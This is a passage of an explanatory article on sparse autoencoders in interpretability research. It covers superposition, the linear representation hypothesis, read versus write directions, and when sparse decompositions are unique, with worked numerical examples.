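# Are sparse autoencoder features faithful, human-communicable units of neural network representation?

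## Sparse autoencoders and the claim made about their features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal state of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that state as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. Many of the items correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. SAEs have been one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability since 2023. This branch of AI research tries to explain a network's behaviour by analysing the computation inside it. People who use SAEs often treat the items as the network's own units of representation, which stay the same in every context and can be named. This claim is much stronger than saying that the lists look sensible, and its parts rest on different evidence.

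### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model passes text through a stack of layers as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token position, called an activation. This list defines an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry, often several hundred or several thousand. A direction is an arrow of length one in the same space. To measure an activation along a direction, we take their dot product, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

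Individual neurons, the single entries of a layer's activation vector, are the obvious units to study, but they often make poor ones because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the image model Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

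Superposition would explain why one neuron can respond to many features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is roughly some property of the input. Each feature gets its own direction, and the directions overlap a little because there isn't room for all of them at right angles. A neuron is one axis of the space, so it can lie at an angle to many feature directions and respond a little to each. Because the directions overlap, when one feature is present, others look slightly present too. This interference stays low as long as few features occur together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) writes this condition as an ordering, with far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features.

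Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a network small enough to inspect completely. The network had to compress five invented features into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. When the features were nearly always present, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it stored extra ones that overlapped. A purely linear version never did this, because filtering out the interference from the overlap required a non-linear step at the output. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks.

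Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, either. Bricken and colleagues worked through a case with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though no features are in superposition. In 2026, some researchers came to doubt that superposition is the right explanation at all.

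### Weak and strong forms of the linear representation hypothesis

Superposition presupposes that features correspond to directions, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues define a linear representation as one that gives each feature its own direction. An activation that holds one feature at strength 3 and another at strength 0.5 is then three times the first direction plus half the second. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested this additivity in an image network. They added the activation for a picture of an elephant to the activation for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the activation for a picture of both. Over ten such examples, the match clearly beat their baseline, while adding the raw pixels did not.

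*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, that some of the features a network uses are linear directions, from a strong form, that all of them are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly softer strong form, "all or the vast majority". Many cases support the weak form, including sentiment, grammatical number, and the latitude and longitude of places. The strong form has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

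More examples of the weak form do not establish the strong form. Lee and colleagues point out that finding a direction for one feature is no evidence that the next feature has one, and the work they survey supports this even within a single model. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, relations whose members often occur together in the training text, such as country and capital, were linear, while those whose members occur together less often, such as company and chief executive, were not. The result also depends heavily on how one defines the feature. Linear classifiers trained on the activations of a network that had learned the board game Othello were 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at telling "my" pieces from "yours".

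The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because any feature that fails the test can be dismissed as not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to specify its model, layer, feature and data. The difference between the two forms matters a good deal for SAEs, because an SAE treats the whole activation as a sum of directions. Anything in the network that is not a direction must end up in the error or be split across several of the SAE's directions.

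Even a perfectly linear feature involves two vectors. The network adds the first, the write direction, to the activation when the feature is present. Projecting the activation onto the second, the read direction, recovers the feature's strength. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate the difference with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature in two dimensions. In a numerical version of their example, let the write vectors be (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy", which are far from perpendicular. The read vector (1, −0.75) still recovers the strength of "cat" exactly, because its dot product is 1 with the "cat" write vector and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with the "happy" one. Exact recovery requires each feature's read vector to be perpendicular to the write vectors of the other features.

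The trick fails with a third direction in the same plane, since no vector in a plane is perpendicular to two different directions. Some interference is then unavoidable, and keeping it small requires that few features be active at once. Garg and colleagues showed that if at most k out of m features are active at once, a non-linear decoder can recover them from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k). A decoder that uses only dot products needs roughly k² in place of k. In both cases the number of dimensions needed grows only logarithmically with m, so a layer can represent exponentially many features, provided that few are active together.

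### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is meant to recover such a set of directions from activations alone, without labels or a list of features to look for. Its hidden units, here called latents, usually far outnumber the dimensions of the activation x.

The encoder comes first. Each latent has a read direction and a bias (a constant to add), and the encoder computes one number per latent: the dot product of x with the read direction, plus the bias. A sparsity rule then sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each surviving value by that latent's write direction and adds up the results, along with a constant vector. In symbols,

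z = σ(Ex + e),  x̂ = Dz + c

where the rows of E are the read directions, σ is the sparsity rule, z lists the latents' values, the columns of D are the write directions, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all of these so as to shrink the squared distance between x and x̂ over millions or billions of activations.

The designs differ mainly in the sparsity rule. The early SAEs used a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and added a penalty to the loss:

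loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The second term is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. An SAE could lower this penalty by making the values tiny and the write directions long, so designers usually fix the write directions at length one. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) used JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold, leaves values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The JumpReLU loss directly penalises the number of active latents. Because that number changes in jumps, it has no slope for training to follow, so the method uses an estimate of the slope near each threshold.

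To see why the rule matters, take an activation of (1.2, 1.6) and a dictionary of three directions, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The activation equals 2 × C. If the encoder uses the same three directions as the decoder, their dot products with the activation are 1.2 for A, 1.6 for B and 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2.0 for C.

| Sparsity rule | Values of A, B, C | Reconstruction | Squared error |
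|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 | (2.4, 3.2) | 4.00 |
| ReLU, bias of −1.6 | 0, 0, 0.4 | (0.24, 0.32) | 2.56 |
| TopK with k = 1 | 0, 0, 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1.8 | 0, 0, 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 |

Without a bias, the ReLU keeps the interference from A and B, so the same content is counted twice. A negative bias sets A and B to zero but also removes most of C's strength. TopK and JumpReLU select which latents are active separately from measuring how active they are. Training would find a better ReLU encoder than this one, but the L1 penalty would still distort its output. If C alone is active with value v, the loss is (2 − v)² + λv, which is smallest at v = 2 − λ/2. The penalty therefore pushes C's activation below its true strength of 2, an effect known as shrinkage.

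The sum 1.2 × A + 1.6 × B also gives exactly the same activation. The only reason to prefer C is that it uses one latent instead of two.

Researchers usually judge an SAE by two numbers. The first, L0, is the average number of latents active on one input. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs, gives 20 to 200 as the typical range. The second, explained variance, is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives it as one minus the ratio of the errors' variance to the activations' variance, each summed over all entries. If the activations have a total variance of 10 and the errors 3.5, the explained variance is 65%.

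Good sparsity and reconstruction scores are necessary but, as Karvonen and colleagues stress, not sufficient. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an SAE of unlimited width gives every possible activation its own latent. It would have an L0 of 1 and perfect reconstruction but would reveal no structure in the activations.

### The founding results, 2023–2024

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Their wording was the boldest of the founding papers. They supposed that activations are sparse sums of "unknown, ground truth network features" and tried to learn a dictionary with a match for each feature. To test the latents, they had a language model describe each one and then predict from the description where it would be active. The latents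 scored better than neurons, random directions and the principal components of the activations. Their lead over independent component analysis, an older method of separating signals, disappeared by the fourth layer, and in the final layer they barely improved on any of the alternatives. The scores were not high in absolute terms. The first five latents in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 would be perfect correlation. The team also edited activations along the latents' directions to make the model complete a sentence with a different person's name, and needed fewer edits than with principal components.

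Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer (the standard design for language models), using 8 billion activations. They focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron did anything similar. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. A blinded rater, who was one of the authors, scored 162 latents and neurons for interpretability. The median score was 12 for latents, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 for neurons, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations, the model kept 79% of the layer's benefit to prediction.

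This paper also discussed whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". It remained agnostic, but treated the similar latents found in a second network as some evidence that the features are real. It used an SAE instead of a more powerful sparse-coding method out of a related concern that a stronger method might find features the network itself cannot read.

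In one control, they randomly shuffled the weights of the trained network and ran the same procedure on the result. The SAE still produced a dictionary, with many latents for single tokens such as "file" and "nature" and others they could not interpret. So the richer latents of the trained network reflect something the network learned in training. But an SAE returns a list of directions whatever it is given, so the list's existence is not evidence that the network uses those directions.

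*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the model's middle layer. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the latents were dead, defined here as never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The best-known latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also to pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on activations from text. Raising its value steered the model's writing towards the bridge. Templeton and colleagues could show that when such a latent was strongly active, the concept was present. They had more trouble measuring how reliably the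 latent was active when the concept was present.

By this point, work on SAEs explicitly started from the linear representation hypothesis and the superposition hypothesis. Templeton and colleagues write that their approach is "based on" both, and that dictionary learning is the natural method if one believes them. Lee and colleagues find that a large share of the papers that invoke the linear hypothesis use it to justify linear tools, including SAEs, without testing it. Meanwhile, SAEs have become more widely available. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, up to the one with 27 billion parameters.

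### The parts of the claim

If someone labels a latent "Golden Gate Bridge" and says it is one of the network's own units, at least six separate things would have to be true for the claim to be correct.

A concept's direction must stay the same across contexts, with only its strength varying. In Klindt and colleagues' example of the concept "pink", subtracting "ball" from "pink ball" should leave the same vector as subtracting "elephant" from "pink elephant". A concept can pass this test and still have no latent of its own, because a dictionary may represent the same activations with other latents.

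The issue is whether the activations uniquely determine the dictionary and the values of its latents. In the small example above, the activation (1.6, 0.8) equals both A + C and 1.6 × A + 0.8 × B. Both sums use two latents, so they have the same L0. The L1 penalty is lower for the first, whose values add up to 2.0 rather than 2.4, but the preference for a lower total comes from the SAE's loss, not from anything the network does.

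Reproducibility means that SAEs trained with different random seeds, sizes or datasets learn matching latents in practice. They might not do so even if a single best dictionary exists, because training can fail to reach it. Runs that use the same sparsity rule also share its biases, so their latents might match even if there is no single best dictionary.

It is also unclear whether a latent is indivisible. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) in a dictionary of 512 latents, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. Even if repeated runs at any one of these sizes agreed perfectly, they would not show which size has the real units.

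None of this shows whether the model uses the latent. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it. A classifier may recover a property from the activations even if the rest of the network does not use that property. Testing for use requires changing the activation and checking whether the output changes to match. A property the network uses also need not correspond to a single direction, since a network can represent a quantity on a circle and compute with it.

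The last part of the claim is that a person can describe the latent in words well enough to tell where it will be active. This alone can mean little, because a latent can be easy to describe even when the network it came from can do nothing useful, as with the latent for the word "file" in Bricken and colleagues' shuffled network. A network might also depend on something nobody has a word for, such as a running tally that matters only between two of its layers, even if it has a fixed direction and an obvious effect on the output.

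## Directions that stay fixed across contexts

A direction is context-invariant if it represents the same feature in every context, where a context is a piece of text and a position in it. The activations for "I went to Paris" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" would then both contain some amount of the same France direction. This can mean either that the feature's read direction is fixed, so the same vector recovers the feature's strength from every activation, or that its write direction is fixed, so the network adds the same vector to the activation whenever the feature is present. SAEs require a fixed write direction because an active latent always contributes a multiple of the same decoder vector.

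A direction that is fixed across contexts can still change from layer to layer. When an attention head copies information from one position to another, it multiplies that information by a fixed matrix M, so a feature stored along d arrives along Md. Researchers often reuse a direction from one layer in another because activations in both layers have the same number of entries. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, object that this does not make the two spaces the same. Separately trained models need not share directions either, and their activations may not even have the same number of entries. Finding the same latent across seeds and dictionary sizes does not show that its meaning is fixed, because SAEs could all learn a latent that means different things in different contexts. Directions can also move in a predictable way. Erdogan and Lucic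 (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, rotated the input images of two small networks by 90 degrees and could predict the new activations from the old ones with a single learned matrix (R² of 0.987).

### The argument from linear maps

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the transformer architecture makes context-invariant structure necessary. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, from which later layers take their input. Some of the operations that read this total are linear maps, which multiply the activation by a matrix that is the same for every text. One is the value-output map of an attention head, which determines what the head copies between positions. Another is the unembedding, which turns the final activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. For one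 of these matrices to extract "France" from an activation, the information has to lie along directions that the matrix reads, whatever the text says.

In their definitions, a feature is a function f that gives each context a value, such as a country. A feature is "communicable" if at least two contexts share a value and a linear interface can recover the value. For the unembedding matrix W_U and the activation h(c) in context c, this means that there is a fixed vector φ such that

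φᵀ W_U h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c,

where g assigns a number to each value (a different number for each, if the condition is to mean much). A feature has an invariant subspace S_f if its part of the activation always lies in S_f, and S_f depends only on the feature and the model's parameters. If S_f is a single line through the origin, the feature has directional invariance.

The theorem states that every communicable feature has an invariant subspace. The proof has three steps:

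1. Combine φ and W_U into one vector, w = W_Uᵀφ. Reading the feature now means taking the dot product w · h(c).
2. If two contexts have the same value, they have the same dot product with w, so the difference between their activations is perpendicular to w. They can differ in any way that leaves this dot product alone.
3. Split each activation into h_f(c) + η(c), where w · h_f(c) equals the full readout and w · η(c) is zero. S_f is the space spanned by all the vectors h_f(c).

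For a feature with K values, S_f has at most K − 1 dimensions. This is because subtracting the mean of the K average activations, one for each value, from each average gives K vectors that add up to zero, and such vectors span at most K − 1 dimensions. A yes/no feature therefore needs only one dimension, which gives it directional invariance. A feature can also use fewer dimensions than the bound allows. For example, days of the week arranged in a circle use two, although the bound allows six.

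Transformers also normalise activations before reading them, a nonlinear step that Saurez and colleagues deal with separately. The usual method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. This sends a fixed direction to another fixed direction, unless all its entries are equal. But the division rescales the feature's strength by an amount that depends on the context, so a readout that is exact after normalisation may not be exact before it.

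A feature is "communicable" here if later parts of the network can read it, even if people have no word for it. The formal condition is weaker still. A typical model has a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens and activations with around 4,000 dimensions, so W_U has far more rows than columns. If its columns are linearly independent, every vector w equals W_Uᵀφ for some φ. Any property that a linear probe can recover exactly from the final activation then counts as communicable, whether or not the network uses it. An attention head's map is more selective because it passes on far fewer dimensions than the activation has.

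### A word's own token as its direction

Saurez and colleagues also draw a practical conclusion, which they call the Self-Reference Property. To find the France direction, one can simply run the token "France" through the model and take the resulting activation, with no labelled examples. They reason that this token expresses its feature as clearly as any context could, so its activation must have a component along the feature's line. This gives

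h_t = λd + η_t,

with η_t perpendicular to d. The activation is proportional to d only if η_t is small, which they assume for tokens with one dominant feature.

This assumption is doubtful even for their own examples. "France" is also a noun, a capitalised word and the name of a country. They subtract the average of all the country tokens to remove what those tokens share before using them as directions. They also treat "Apple" as the sum of a fruit direction and a company direction, but its activation cannot be proportional to both.

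To test this property, they measured the cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one) between each class's token and the average activation for indirect descriptions of the class. In LLaMA3-8B, the token matched its own class better than the other classes in 91.5% of attention heads for countries, 97.6% for animals, 86.0% for cartoon characters and 89.6% for emotions. (The paper's main text gives a slightly higher range.) So the tokens carry information about their classes, which is also why the paper can build classifiers from them. But a token could pass this test and still be a poor estimate of its class's direction, for example if it were 60 degrees from its own class and 70 degrees from the others.

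### The modular-division test

If linear readouts force features into fixed subspaces, removing the linear readout should remove that constraint. Saurez and colleagues tested this on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. Transformers that learn such tasks often arrange the numbers in a circle, an arrangement known as a Fourier representation. The team trained a two-layer transformer with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small non-linear network, in place of its linear unembedding. They also trained a linear probe on the same activations without letting it affect the transformer.

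The MLP head reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, and the linear probe about 20%. Guessing among the 97 possible answers would be right about 1% of the time. The numbers were scattered in this run, with no visible circle. Other random seeds produced the circle, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. Saurez and colleagues conclude that non-linear readouts permit directional structure but do not require it.

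They report no matching runs with a linear head. Part of the result would be true by definition, because a linear head with 95% accuracy is itself a linear probe with 95% accuracy. But they would need those runs to learn whether a linear head also leads to the circle, and how often. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) instead attributes linear structure to the next-token objective together with the implicit bias of gradient descent, its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. The runs without a circle show that training with an MLP head does not always produce one, but they do not show whether the architecture or the training produces linear structure in ordinary models.

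The test also raises a problem for the argument, because the transformer's final activations could take a form that a linear probe could not read well, even though the transformer still had linear value-output maps. Ordinary transformers have an MLP in every layer, and these MLPs read the residual stream much as the MLP head did in the test. If only MLPs use a feature, the network might store it in a form that no linear probe can recover.

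### Decodability in every context

The condition for a communicable feature has to hold exactly and in every context, but real probes make errors, and researchers can only test them on the contexts they sample. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) show that a probe that works well in one context can fail badly in another. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with either the right or the wrong answer attached. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to the activations at the answer token. This "factuality" direction cleanly separated right from wrong answers to new questions. But when a short exchange about "opposite day" came before the questions, wrong answers scored as more factual than right ones.

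This first direction may have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which usually matches the truth. The team therefore fitted a new direction on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts. It handled the opposite-day prompt but still failed in longer conversations. In one, the model's lines were about its own consciousness, and in another they described the spiritual power of chakras and ended with the model calling itself a god. Scores for general questions stayed roughly the same, but on questions about the conversation's topic, the answers the researchers counted as factual and non-factual swapped sides. When the model played both parts in an argument about whether it was conscious, the scores shifted back and forth with the role. Stories presented as fiction had a much weaker effect, and the 4-billion-parameter version of the model changed little in any of the conversations.

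These results do not refute the theorem, which applies only to features that are decodable in every context, but they do mean that high accuracy in ordinary contexts is poor evidence that a feature is decodable in all of them. The model may represent factuality differently in these conversations, or the direction may always have represented something else, such as what the current role would assert. In the second case, the direction could be context-invariant and only its label wrong. Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, although they tested few conversations and could not verify that the direction causally affected the answers. Either possibility is a problem for SAEs, because people label a latent from a sample of contexts and then use that label in every context.

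### Why a read direction does not give a write direction

Even if decodability were perfect, the theorem would fix only a read direction. Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, when they tried to interpret classifiers trained on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two sensors. The first records a brain signal z plus interference n from the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The pair of measurements is

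h = (z + n, n) = z(1, 0) + n(1, 1).

Like the read vector for "cat" in the earlier example, (1, −1) cancels the other quantity, because its dot product with h is z + n − n = z. But the signal's write direction is (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away. The weight of −1 does not mean that the second sensor picks up the signal. Haufe and colleagues call the read direction a filter and the write direction a pattern.

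In the theorem's terms, w is (1, −1). The third step of the proof requires only that w · h_f equal the readout. For z = 1, the vectors (1, 0), (0.5, −0.5) and (2, 1) all meet this condition. The condition therefore doesn't make the split unique, although Saurez and colleagues call it unique. One could even let h_f be the whole activation and set η to zero, which would make S_f the span of all the activations. Taking the part of h that lies along w does give a single line, but this line is the read direction, which is already assumed in the definition of a communicable feature.

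The direction (1, −1) doesn't isolate the feature either. If we remove the part of h along it, the remainder is (n + z/2)(1, 1), which still varies with the signal. So the claim that everything relevant to the feature lies in S_f is false for this choice.

The proof of the K − 1 bound leads to a different line, the one through the average activations for each value of z. Suppose z is either 0 or 1. If the heartbeat averages zero in both cases, the average activations are (0, 0) and (1, 0), which differ along the write direction. If the heartbeat instead averages 0.5 when z is 1, the difference becomes (1.5, 0.5), which is neither the read direction nor the write direction.

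The write direction can even change with the context while the readout stays perfect. Imagine a network that adds (1, 0) for some feature in formal text and (2, 1) in casual text. The dot product with (1, −1) is 1 in both cases, so the feature is communicable, but the network does not always add the same vector. We could also describe (2, 1) as the usual (1, 0) plus (1, 1), and we could not use the readout to decide which description is better. An SAE has to reconstruct the whole activation, so it might learn one latent for (1, 0) and another for (2, 1).

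A read direction does lead to a write direction if we also know how the data vary. Haufe and colleagues prove that for a single quantity, the write direction is proportional to Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, provided that everything else in the data is uncorrelated with that quantity. If z and n are independent and each has variance 1, then

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and Σw = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0),

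which is correct. If z and n instead have a covariance of 0.5, the same formula gives (1.5, 0.5). An estimated write direction can therefore depend on which texts a researcher samples, even when the read direction does not. The two directions coincide if the entries of the data are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but Haufe and colleagues note that neuroimaging data are hardly ever uncorrelated. Superposition makes this unlikely in language models too, because the write directions overlap.

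### The choice of inner product

The 45-degree angle depends on the coordinates. Suppose we replace each pair (a, b) with (a − b, b). The signal's write direction is still (1, 0), while the heartbeat's becomes (0, 1). The read vector must become (1, 0) to give the same answers as before, so it now points in the signal's write direction. The angle between two vectors depends on the inner product, which is the rule for measuring lengths and angles, and the ordinary dot product is only one choice.

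*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) showed that training does not settle this choice at a language model's output. The model's probabilities depend on the activation λ and each word's output vector γ only through the product λᵀγ. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse transpose of A leaves all these products unchanged. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it has the same value for both versions, even though the angles between the vectors may be very different. In a related result, Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule can turn read vectors into write vectors consistently under every invertible change of coordinates, unless one also chooses an inner product.

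Park, Choe and Veitch therefore choose an inner product by its meaning. Under their "causal inner product", concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, are at right angles. They prove that the read and write directions of a concept then coincide, under some conditions on the available concepts. In the original coordinates, their estimate of the write direction is

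λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_W,

where γ_W is the read direction and Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output vectors across the vocabulary. In LLaMA-2 7B, 26 of 27 concepts had a consistent direction between matched words, such as "king" and "queen", and the exception was the relation between a thing and its part. Adding the male-to-female vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but left the balance between "King" and "king" roughly unchanged.

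Park, Choe and Veitch chose the simplest of the many inner products that satisfy their condition. They found that most unrelated concepts were nearly at right angles under it, but this is weak evidence that they had found the model's own geometry. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same orthogonality practically everywhere, including in places where it should not appear. High-dimensional vectors are often nearly perpendicular anyway, and rescaling by the covariance can add to the effect. The steering result is stronger evidence because it measures the effect on the output. Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient descent can favour the ordinary dot product even though the objective does not. Park, Choe and Veitch do not address the intermediate layers, where researchers usually train SAEs.

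In later work on the same final layer, a fixed read direction goes with a different write direction in each context. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, describe adding a probe's vector to an activation as a "type mismatch", because it uses a read vector as a write vector. They looked instead for the change that moves the probe's reading by a set amount while disturbing the output probabilities as little as possible. For a small step, this change Δλ solves

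Cov[γ | λ] Δλ = εβ,

where β is the probe's vector, ε is the size of the step and the covariance weights each word by its current probability. Those probabilities change with the context, so Δλ does too. In one example, the team steered Gemma 3 4B from verbs such as "maintain" towards "maintains". Adding the probe's vector directly leaked a lot of probability to unrelated words such as "to", while their method moved it straight to the intended verbs. This concerns the best way to intervene, which may not be how the network itself writes the feature.

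### From the theorem to SAE decoders

To support claims about SAE decoders, the argument would have to show that the network adds the same vector whenever a feature is present, and that minimising an SAE's loss recovers this vector. Saurez and colleagues come closest in a separate argument about capacity. They argue that because a model has far more tokens than dimensions, the best solution is to build each token's output vector from a small set of shared feature directions, much as an SAE builds activations from its dictionary. But in their proof they compare this only with giving every token its own direction, not with other ways of sharing directions. The shared directions also come from the unembedding matrix, so they are again read directions.

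The SAE's loss also depends on an inner product. Yao and colleagues show that if we apply an invertible matrix to every activation, we can adjust the SAE's weights so that every latent keeps the same value. But the matrix also transforms the reconstruction errors, and it leaves every squared error unchanged only if it preserves lengths. Training an SAE from scratch in the new coordinates could therefore produce different latents, even if the later layers were adjusted to compute the same function.

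Saurez and colleagues restrict their theorem to features that pass through linear interfaces, and do not settle when an invariant subspace is a single line. They concede that features used in non-linear gating may not be invariant in the same way. Their example is the part of attention that determines which positions a head copies from. In its basic form, the head computes a query vector q at one position and compares it with a key W_K h at another, where h is the activation there and W_K is a fixed matrix. The score, q · (W_K h), equals (W_Kᵀq) · h. It is linear in h, but the direction it reads, W_Kᵀq, changes with the query and so with the rest of the text.

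## When a sparse decomposition has only one solution

Even if a network always added the same vector for a given feature, an SAE would receive only the sum of many such vectors. It can recover the individual vectors only if no other set of vectors fits equally well. If the dictionary is known, each activation must have only one sparse set of latent values. But an SAE also has to learn the dictionary, so there must also be no other dictionary that fits the same activations equally well.

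### Uniqueness with a known dictionary

A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more directions than the activation has dimensions, so some of its directions are combinations of others. In the earlier example with A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), the sum 0.6A + 0.8B − C is zero. We can add any multiple of this sum to a decomposition without changing the activation, so every activation has infinitely many decompositions.

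Sparsity can rule out all but one decomposition of an activation. Suppose two different lists of latent values, each with at most K non-zero entries, give the same activation. Their difference has at most 2K non-zero entries, and the decoder maps it to zero. This is impossible if every set of up to 2K directions is linearly independent. In the example, any two directions are independent, so a multiple of C has only one decomposition with K = 1. With K = 2 the guarantee fails because the three directions are dependent, which is why (1.6, 0.8) had more than one decomposition earlier.

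Randomly chosen directions in n dimensions almost surely pass this test for any K up to n/2. But if some directions are barely independent, a tiny error in the activation can correspond to a large change in the latent values. A useful guarantee therefore requires the directions to be independent by some margin.

One way to get a margin is to limit the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary. A classical result, which Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, adapt to neural networks, states that a decomposition with at most K active latents is unique if

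μ < 1/(2K − 1).

To prove it, let h be the difference between two such decompositions. If the directions were perpendicular, the squared length of Dh would be the sum of the squared entries of h. Overlaps between up to 2K directions can reduce it by at most a fraction (2K − 1)μ, so

‖Dh‖² ≥ (1 − (2K − 1)μ) ‖h‖².

If the bracket is positive, Dh is zero only when h is zero. The sparse decomposition then also has the lowest L1 penalty of any exact decomposition, so an algorithm can find it without trying every combination of latents.

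For K = 50, μ must be below 1/99, or about 0.010. Activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.021. The condition depends on the largest cosine, which would be about 0.14 among 221,000 random directions. That guarantees uniqueness for at most four active latents. Better-spaced directions could raise this limit to 24 at most, because the Welch bound keeps μ above 0.0207 for any dictionary of this size.

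A dictionary that fails this condition may still give unique decompositions, because the proof assumes the worst case, in which every overlap is as large as the largest one and they all add up. If 99 other directions each overlapped with one direction by 0.021, all with the same sign, the total interference would be about 2.1. If the signs were random, most of it would cancel, leaving about √99 × 0.021, or 0.21.

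The restricted isometry property accounts for this cancellation because it concerns whole sets of directions rather than pairs. Only its lower bound matters for uniqueness, which requires ‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every v with at most 2K non-zero entries. Random directions very probably satisfy this bound if the number of dimensions is a large enough multiple of K log(m/K), where m is the number of directions, whereas the coherence condition needs roughly K² dimensions. Average-case conditions are less demanding still, since they require uniqueness for most combinations of latents rather than all of them. Two nearly identical directions violate both worst-case conditions, but they cause no ambiguity in activations that use neither. Checking restricted isometry for a given dictionary is NP-hard, whereas the coherence of a trained SAE is easy to compute.

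### Uniqueness of the dictionary itself

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, studied the harder problem, in which the dictionary is unknown as well. They start from a postulate that makes the strong linear representation hypothesis precise. For every text x, the activation is

f(x) = Az(x),

where the columns of A are M directions of length one, called atoms, and z(x) lists their strengths. The strengths are never negative, and at most K of them are non-zero for any text. A must also satisfy the restricted isometry inequality above.

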